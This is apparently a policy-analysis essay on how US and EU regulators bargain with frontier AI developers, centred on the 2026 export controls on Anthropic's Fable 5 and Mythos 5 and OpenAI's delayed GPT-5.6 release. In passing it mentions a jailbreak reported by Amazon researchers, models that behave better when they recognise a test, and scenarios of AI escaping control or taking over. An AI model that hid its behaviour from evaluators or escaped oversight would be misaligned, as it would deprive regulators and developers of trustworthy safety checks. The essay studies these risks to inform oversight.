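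The draft and signed versions of the order differ mainly in how long the government can examine a model before its developer gives other trusted partners access. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If 90 and 14 days were what the two sides really wanted, the industry got nearly four-fifths of the reduction it asked for. Negotiators rarely open with what they really want, so the true share could be quite different.

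Under the order, the Treasury and two security agencies set a classified benchmark that determines which models count as "covered" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) and expressly disclaims any authority to require licences for AI models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

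### How two models went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

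Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and other companies warned the government, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

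Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had described only a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that if a finding like that justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

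Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took its side in an open letter.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Because of this dispute with the administration, an assessor cannot tell from the June order alone how much safety concerns motivated it.

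### Whether the government had the power

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence if its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Lawfare notes that this notice, sent as a private letter, takes effect immediately and without the public consultation that a new rule would need.

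People who use Fable 5 never receive the model; they send it a question over the internet and get an answer. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The second provision also concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreigner.

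The government's best reply is that access can give away the model itself, because a rival can train a copy on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this is enough. Export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover a program's source code but exempt the version that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from that version. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

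Doubts about its legality did little to weaken the threat. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Courts rarely settle a new legal question in a week, and a developer loses money every day its model is offline. Anthropic had also filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, which made a long dispute even less attractive.

### What Anthropic gave up

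The government let around 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says it works more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. If weaker models can do the same things, this concession added little safety and made the product worse for honest users.

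The company's promises about future models are probably worth more. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to work beside government evaluators and provide computing power for their research. Anthropic was already doing some of this work, so only the expansion counts as a concession. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for later models. The full concession could be larger if there are also private terms.

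Staff and computing power from Anthropic would let CAISI run more tests, but CAISI would then depend on Anthropic for part of its capacity to judge Anthropic. Agrell and Gautier's theory of soft capture describes this danger, which can arise without bad faith on either side. Congress could reduce the danger by paying for the computing power itself.

In Rubinstein's version of bargaining with a fixed cost of delay, the side that loses less from each round gets nearly everything. Every day offline hurt Anthropic more than the Commerce Department, so the model predicts very large concessions. The concessions made public look smaller. The government was under pressure too, since the order kept a useful tool from American cyber defenders and risked a court ruling that would limit the government's powers.

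The episode also resembles hold-up, if Reuters' source is right that officials approved Fable 5 before its release. The government made its new demand after customers had begun to rely on the model and withdrawing it had become expensive. Developers who expect such demands will value official approval less. They may ask for approval in writing or release their models to a few customers first.

### Why OpenAI agreed to wait

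Two weeks later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a few customers. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked it to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). They cited no law requiring it to agree. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release.

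The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot. The public release followed on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

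| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, then Commerce |
| Legal basis | Export controls, on disputed grounds | None, only a request |
| What the developer accepted | A new classifier and wider government access | A limited preview and more tests |
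| How long it took | 18 days until the controls ended | 13 days from preview to public release |

The rule for voluntary measures under a threat can explain OpenAI's choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-week delay would cost OpenAI $40 million and an order like Anthropic's would cost it $200 million. OpenAI should then accept the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by at least 20 percentage points. That was a reasonable fear after what had just happened to Anthropic. The White House could therefore get this concession without offering a relaxation in return.

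OpenAI may have had reasons besides fear to cooperate, such as wanting the tests or expecting that cooperation would give it more say over the permanent rules. It had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios' source.

OpenAI also tried to stop the concession from becoming a precedent. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked the government picking the customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. A developer that feared the ratchet effect would behave this way, agreeing once while saying publicly that the government should not expect the same next time.

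The softer treatment of OpenAI could be a reward for cooperating early, or a result of timing, since nobody was using GPT-5.6 yet. It could also reflect politics. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, called the government's approach to Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He isn't a neutral judge, because Anthropic is a large donor to his network, but the government had published no standard that would prove him wrong. How officials treat a later model of similar ability from a company on good terms with the White House would be a fair test of the political explanation.

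### Auditors, guests and investigators

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no law penalises a company that breaks the accord.

Evaluators inside a company could make broken promises easier to detect. In the earlier invented example, a developer had a 50% chance of being caught and needed a patience of at least 0.8 to keep its testing promise. If evaluators raised the chance of detection to 80%, a patience of about 0.71 would be enough. This works only if the evaluators can report their findings to somebody with the power to act. A developer that can remove them or veto their reports has given up much less than the pledge suggests.

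The accord puts auditors in a similar position. The companies have until the end of December to hire them, so an assessor can soon check who they are and what they may examine. Meeting the deadline proves little, because a company can do so by hiring an auditor who sees only documents. A more demanding check is whether any auditor publishes a finding its client dislikes.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could make these promises partly enforceable. At the end of September an official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand internal documents and treat a false public promise as deception. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can negotiate an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks it. Such an order would outlast several presidents, unlike almost everything else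 in Washington's dealings with developers.

Companies may respond by making vaguer promises, as they may under Illinois's audit law. If they do, the FTC will have made existing promises safer to rely on but specific new ones harder to obtain.

### What the models predict for each regulator

How well a regulator can make developers keep their commitments depends on how likely it is to detect a violation, what sanction it can impose, how long it will keep dealing with them, and what it can do if talks fail.

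| | European Commission | US Commerce Department and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Can demand documents and access, but had 36 staff for evaluations in August | Strong tests of models that developers choose to share, plus tips from other companies |
| Sanction | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on market access | No fine for refusing tests, but sudden export controls |
| Tenure | A permanent institution with powers set by law | CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May, and political appointees change with the president |
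| If talks fail | It can enforce the Act without the developer's consent | It must use other laws, apply pressure or give up |

On this evidence, the models predict that Brussels will get steady but modest concessions, and that developers will save their lobbying for times when the law is open to change. They also predict that the Commission, with so few evaluators, will rely heavily on what developers tell it. For Washington, they predict large concessions when officials are alarmed and much smaller ones at other times.

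Tenure helps explain the form of the American order. Suppose that in December 2026 a Commerce secretary has two years left, a yearly patience of 0.95 and a 20% chance of leaving each year. (The last two figures are invented.) A benefit of $1 a year starting next year is worth only $1.34 to the secretary, while strict oversight in the earlier example required a value of $3. An official in this position has little reason to start a long programme of inspections, but a letter takes almost no effort and has an effect the same day.

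A sudden sanction can frighten developers without making them behave better. Deterrence depends on how much a violation raises the chance of punishment:

(chance if the developer breaks its promise − chance if it keeps it) × loss from the sanction.

Suppose a developer has a turnover of $40 billion a year, including $12 billion from its newest model. An 18-day suspension of that model costs it about $592 million, and the largest European fine would be $1.2 billion. Suppose Washington would suspend the model 25% of the time after a broken promise, but also 15% of the time when the developer had done nothing wrong. Breaking the promise then adds only $59 million to the developer's expected loss. If Brussels would impose the full fine after 10% of violations, two years later, and never on an innocent developer, its threat is worth $97 million at a patience of 0.9. (All these figures are invented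 except the 18 days and the 3% limit on fines.)

Brussels therefore deters violations more in this example, although it is slower and less likely to act than Washington. Washington could raise the cost of breaking a promise, without any new power, by publishing a standard for suspensions. If the standard cut mistaken suspensions from 15% to 5%, that cost would rise to $118 million. The order against Anthropic gave developers little reason to behave well if the company had tested the model with officials and received their approval.

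The record fits these predictions only partly. The large American concessions did come when officials were alarmed, and the Commission has so far moved slowly. But the models don't explain why developers gave CAISI so much access before June, when it had little power and an uncertain future. The developers may have valued free testing by government experts, or wanted officials to share the blame if something went wrong. Neither motive depends on the government's patience, and both could persist under a new president.

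Washington also learned of the Fable 5 problem from Amazon, not from its own tests. Rivals and business partners have the skill to find such flaws and sometimes a reason to report them, but they may also exaggerate, because a suspended competitor loses customers. No evidence shows that Amazon exaggerated, and it has since joined Anthropic's effort to write a common scale for jailbreaks. But a regulator that acts on tips within hours gives companies an easy way to harm a rival.

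### An industry-funded regulator

In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation that charges its members fees, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

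The proposal would address several of Washington's weaknesses. A body with its own income could pay for expert testers and keep them when the government changed. It could also settle disputes like the one over Fable 5 using a standard everyone knew in advance. Anthropic and its partners propose to score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. A standing body could have checked this claim in a few days while the model stayed online.

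FINRA also differs from the private overseers that Hadfield and Clark suggested, because brokers cannot shop around for a lenient overseer. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports mainly because the companies they audited could do so.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on the number of members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. If five developers paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the new body's budget and would know its senior staff well. They could also write testing rules that suited their own methods and put newcomers at a disadvantage. Long tenure would help the body enforce promises, but it would also help the body and the developers trust each other with secret favours.

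A regulator funded by its industry may not be vigilant, even when it has thousands of members. A 2009 FINRA review found that the organization had received several warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, whose brokerage was a member, years before the authorities exposed his fraud.

Congress could lower these risks by making membership compulsory, setting the fees in law and giving people from outside the industry most of the seats on the board. FINRA's rules require more public members than industry members. CAISI would need the right to repeat any test and its own budget for doing so, since a government that relied entirely on the new body could not detect its mistakes. Without compulsory membership, a developer could leave after its first bad report, and the body would have even less power than CAISI has now.

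Hassabis's company would be among those that have to pay and comply, so his support makes the idea more practical but is weak evidence of whether it would be strict. The developers' reaction to a version with compulsory membership, public control of the board and the power to stop a release would be better evidence.

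## Checking whether the models' assumptions hold for AI

A paper mill that breaks a pollution rule this year will still be running next year, when the regulator can fine it. The models of patience, punishment and collusion rely on conditions like this, which usually hold in the industries economists had in mind but may not hold for AI.

### A relationship with a last round

The promise-keeping model assumes that a regulator and a developer will keep dealing with each other, with about the same amount at stake each year. If both know when the last round will come, cooperation can collapse long before then.

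Scholz's pollution example shows why. The last year is like a single encounter, so the firm evades and the regulator is strict. In the year before, the regulator would like to reward compliance by being flexible the next year, but the firm knows the regulator will be strict then anyway, so it evades that year too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A reputation can delay the collapse of cooperation, as it did for the developer that threatened five states in turn and had to start paying only in the fourth.

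In practice, nobody knows the date. Let h be the chance that punishment stops being possible before the next round, and g the growth in the stakes from one round to the next. An assessor can include both by replacing the developer's patience, d, with

D = d × g × (1 − h).

The developer then keeps a promise that costs at most qL × D/(1 − D), where qL is its expected yearly loss from being caught. In the invented testing example, qL is $5 million and the tests cost $20 million a year. With a patience of 0.9, steady stakes and lasting sanctions, the limit was $45 million, well above the cost of the tests. If h is 0.5, the limit falls to about $4 million. If the stakes also grow by half each year, it is about $10 million. Both limits are below the cost of the tests, so the developer skips them.

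Without growth, the developer keeps its promise only if h is below about 11%. With a g of 1.5, it keeps its promise for h up to 41%, because it has more to lose later. But growth helps only while the bigger rounds are still ahead. A developer that thinks this year will decide who leads the industry expects less to be at stake afterwards. If g is 0.5, the limit is again about $4 million, even if sanctions are certain to last.

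A higher h also weakens the regulator's threat. In the same invented example, strict oversight is worthwhile for the regulator only if h is below about 17%. Corrupt promises become less credible too. With an h of 50%, the largest promised secret favour that an official could believe in would fall from $82 million to $29 million.

### Whether automated research could end the game

The most likely cause of a last round in AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help. A developer far ahead of its rivals might become too powerful for a government to punish, or its systems might escape everyone's control.

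The best evidence on how close this is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had more than eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

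When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one counts unreleased models.

Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development.

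Britain's AI Security Institute is less certain. Its leaders warned the prime minister in a letter published on 30 November that progress could speed up considerably in 2027, but admitted that they did not know when or by how much, Inc. Russia reports. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. Experts at a July 2025 workshop also disagreed about how far AI research could be automated, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

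The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models improved only about twice as fast. Unless the employees greatly exaggerated, something other than their output already limits progress.

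These forecasts concern what AI can do, but an assessor also needs the chance that governments could then no longer punish a developer. As an invented example, suppose that full automation has a 40% chance of arriving next year and would end regulators' power half the time. If the resulting h of 20% applied every year, the invented developer would keep promises costing at most $13 million, so it would skip the tests. If automation ended regulators' power only a quarter of the time, the limit would rise to $21 million and the developer would barely keep its word. The case for relying on promises therefore depends on how likely automation is to end regulators' power, which nobody knows.

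### Breaches nobody sees and harm nobody can repair

Tit-for-tat and the promise-keeping model both need a regulator that notices breaches and a public that can recover from them.

Many important breaches could happen before a model is released. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Much of the oversight in Washington begins only when a developer prepares a release, so officials may learn about a dangerous model late. If the chance of detecting a breach in internal use were 10%, the invented developer would keep only promises that cost it less than $9 million, even with no foreseeable last round.

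Judging whether Anthropic has crossed its own warning threshold depends heavily on access to private information. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set the threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version of the report, it said the speed-up had plausibly exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

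Outside evaluators therefore noticed something that readers of the public report could not. But Anthropic had invited them, and it redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may be right, but a regulator legally entitled to see the evidence in confidence could check the work without publishing those details. The review also came out nearly four months after the date it assessed, which at twice the old pace is more than seven months' worth of earlier progress.

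Gaps in the law can also hide breaches. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, EU lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models behind them. Of the four kinds of harm it lists, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

AI models may also behave better when they recognise a test. METR raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to an automated summary on PulseAugur. A developer can then pass a dangerous model in good faith, and penalties can't deter a breach the developer doesn't know about. If this behaviour cut the regulator's detection rate in the earlier invented example from 90% to the developer's 60%, the regulator's independence would be worth very little.

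Catastrophic harm is a problem even with perfect detection, because tit-for-tat reacts only after the first breach. Suppose, using invented figures, that a breach has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the European fine in the earlier example cost the developer an average of only about $120 million per violation. Regulators also can't collect more than a company owns, and fines can't reverse deaths. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going very badly, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

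For such risks, a regulator has to be able to stop a model before it causes harm. Three bills now before Congress would create a regulator with that power, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. That approval would still come too late to prevent harm that a model causes inside the company before release.

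### More than one regulator

The bargaining models have a developer facing one regulator. Many governments regulate AI, and a developer can play them off against each other.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a two-stage game. Within one country, the government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to companies abroad. Companies can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China. Internationally, governments also compete for investment and influence, while companies look for the most convenient rules.

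*AI regulation* (Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments must choose between two risks. One is regulatory arbitrage, where companies use differences between countries' rules to avoid the strict ones. The other is regulatory fragmentation, where the rules differ so much that a company must build separate products or give up some markets. A government that tolerates products made under laxer rules elsewhere invites arbitrage. Enforcing its own rules on everyone prevents arbitrage but adds to fragmentation, and companies have to spread their costs over fewer customers.

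If the invented testing rule costs a developer $100 million a year and one country's market earns it $60 million, the developer leaves that market. If two such countries accept the same tests, the developer earns $120 million for the same $100 million cost, so it stays and complies. A club of countries can therefore require more than any member could alone, and Lancieri and colleagues think such clubs may form among countries with similar interests.

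They expected governments to insist on their own rules where it mattered most to them and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They also expected the United States to attract developers with light regulation, a prediction that has held up poorly. The Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, three states adopted similar AI laws, and the federal government forced two models offline. But federal safeguards remain largely voluntary, as Tam notes in *United States*.

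Arbitrage can also happen within a single legal system. The AI Act lets companies test systems under supervision in "regulatory sandboxes" run by national authorities. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that companies will choose the most convenient sandbox, and that a sandbox's reputation for capture might attract them. The Commission can issue guidelines to make participation count equally across the EU. That prevents fragmentation, but makes the most lenient sandbox more attractive unless all of them also apply the same standards.

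Several regulators can also be better than one if a developer has to satisfy them all. If two regulators each have an independent 50% chance of catching a breach, at least one will catch it 75% of the time. If a finding by either led to the same strict oversight, the hypothetical developer would need a patience of only 0.73 to keep its promise, instead of 0.8. But each regulator may demand something of its own, as the officers at Aceh's checkpoints did. An assessor should therefore find out whether the developer can choose its regulator before treating a large number of regulators as a weakness.

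### A state with interests of its own

Laffont and Tirole's model of collusion assumes a public-spirited government that a dishonest regulator might deceive. Real governments also buy AI, promote it and compete with other states over it.

In the menu-auction example, $300 million of public harm put the price of a relaxation at $30 million. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the policymaker also believes dropping the rule would give the country a technological lead worth $200 million. The perceived net harm is then $100 million, and the price falls to $10 million. If the policymaker believes the lead is worth $300 million, the developer gets the relaxation without paying. An assessor would then find no payment or threat, and the relaxation would count as capture only if the industry had persuaded the policymaker that the lead was worth that much.

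Developers do make that argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites submissions in which OpenAI warned that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and Google described AI as a global competition that policy would decide. AP reports that President Trump already sees the industry as vital to global competition and to the American stock market. He may therefore have needed little persuading.

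Abiri rejects the argument that a country should weaken safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead a country gains this way won't last. But when the gap is small, a country could lose its lead after a short delay, which is what supporters of deregulation fear. Abiri's claim that good rules help innovation is weaker. Part of his evidence is a study of British financial firms whose funding rose by 15% after they entered a regulatory sandbox, which is not a typical strict rule.

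Lancieri and colleagues describe strict Chinese controls over training data and foreign systems. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) therefore overstates the contrast when it claims that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home.

Buying AI gives a government another way to influence developers, because it can punish them by taking its business elsewhere. But it may also hesitate to suspend a model that its own army uses. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask whether the military's relationships with frontier developers have influenced its procurement and other decisions. It also expects questions about the mission of CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The original name included the word "safety", though the change is only weak evidence about the mission.

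Informal deals make these motives hard to tell apart. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, observe that officials lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI through informal negotiation. They cite legal scholars who find such regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute. If officials had to publish their reasons for imposing and lifting a restriction, an assessor could at least compare those reasons across companies.

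### Disagreement about the public interest

Calculating whether relaxing regulation harms society always requires a figure for the harm. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who agree on the goals may still weigh them differently. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes this weighing as a political question that experts cannot settle.

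Disagreement about how bad accidents are can change whether a regulator's decision looks like capture. The hypothetical testing rule prevents $300 million of harm a year and costs $100 million, for a net benefit of $200 million. Suppose the lighter measure prevents $250 million of harm and costs $20 million. Its net benefit is $230 million, so the regulator is right to replace the rule with it. But someone who thinks each accident is twice as bad puts the net benefit at $500 million for the rule and $480 million for the lighter measure, and sees the replacement as a possible case of capture.

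The two options are equally good if the harm is 1.6 times the regulator's estimate. An assessor can publish that figure so that readers can judge whether they would put the harm above or below it. A charge of capture is much stronger if the decision looks bad at every weight on harm that informed people defend.

### When a safety rule lowers safety

In the models discussed so far, a safety concession always produces at least some safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule on the wrong company can reduce safety.

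In their simplest model, a creator builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. Each can invest in safety, and customers pay more for a safer product. Revenue equals the product's safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table assumes the two companies split the revenue equally.

| | Safety from the creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
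|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the final product | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the creator can stop investing, because the specialist has to make up the difference or leave the market. The creator saves money, the specialist earns almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

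A lower minimum can do more damage. If the creator and the specialist split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 cuts safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the creator does better by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both a share, some weak minimum for the specialist alone will backfire.

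Rules for both companies double the final safety and raise both profits. The companies could not achieve this by agreement. If the creator invested 0.5 and the specialist had promised to bring the product up to 1, the specialist could stop at 0.75 instead, raising its own profit from 0.25 to 0.313 and reducing the creator's to 0.125. The specialist moves last, so the creator cannot punish it. A binding rule prevents the specialist from stopping early, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

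The backfiring result requires a creator that voluntarily invests in safety because customers pay for it. Customers will pay for correct medical advice, but much less to protect strangers from a bioweapon. A creator that never spent anything on preventing such attacks has no such spending to cut. The effect is therefore more plausible for everyday reliability than for catastrophic risks. It should also be weaker where one company builds both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

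The model still gives reason to worry about the White House's proposal to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. If the remaining state rules were weak and fell mainly on companies that adapt AI models, developers could leave more of the safety work to those companies. By contrast, the European Omnibus delayed duties for many uses and left frontier developers' duties in place.

Concessions can have other problems. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use protective technologies to steer oversight towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A concession may also add little protection, which was perhaps the case with Anthropic's new classifier in June. An assessor should therefore measure the risk that remains after a concession, including risks that move to another company.

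### Which failures matter most

An assumption ranks higher in the table if its failure would overturn more of the earlier conclusions. It ranks lower if the evidence that it fails is thin or an assessor can easily correct for the failure.

| Rank | Assumption | What changes if it fails | Evidence that it fails for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulators detect breaches, and the public can recover from the harm | Punishment afterwards is not enough, so regulators need access and the power to stop a model beforehand | Strong for internal use; less certain for models that recognise tests |
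| 2 | The relationship continues, with steady stakes | Promises, threats and secret favours all lose much of their force | AI research is speeding up, but forecasts of a last round differ widely |
| 3 | A safety concession makes people safer | A cheap concession may be worth nothing, or less than nothing | A theoretical model and a few doubtful concessions |
| 4 | The state is neutral | Developers can get relaxations without paying, so low spending reveals little | Strong in the United States |
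| 5 | People agree on the public interest | The same decision can look like good policy or capture | Strong, but an assessor can show the result for different weights |
| 6 | There is a single regulator | Developers gain if they can choose between regulators and may lose if they must satisfy all of them | Certain, but the effects partly cancel out |
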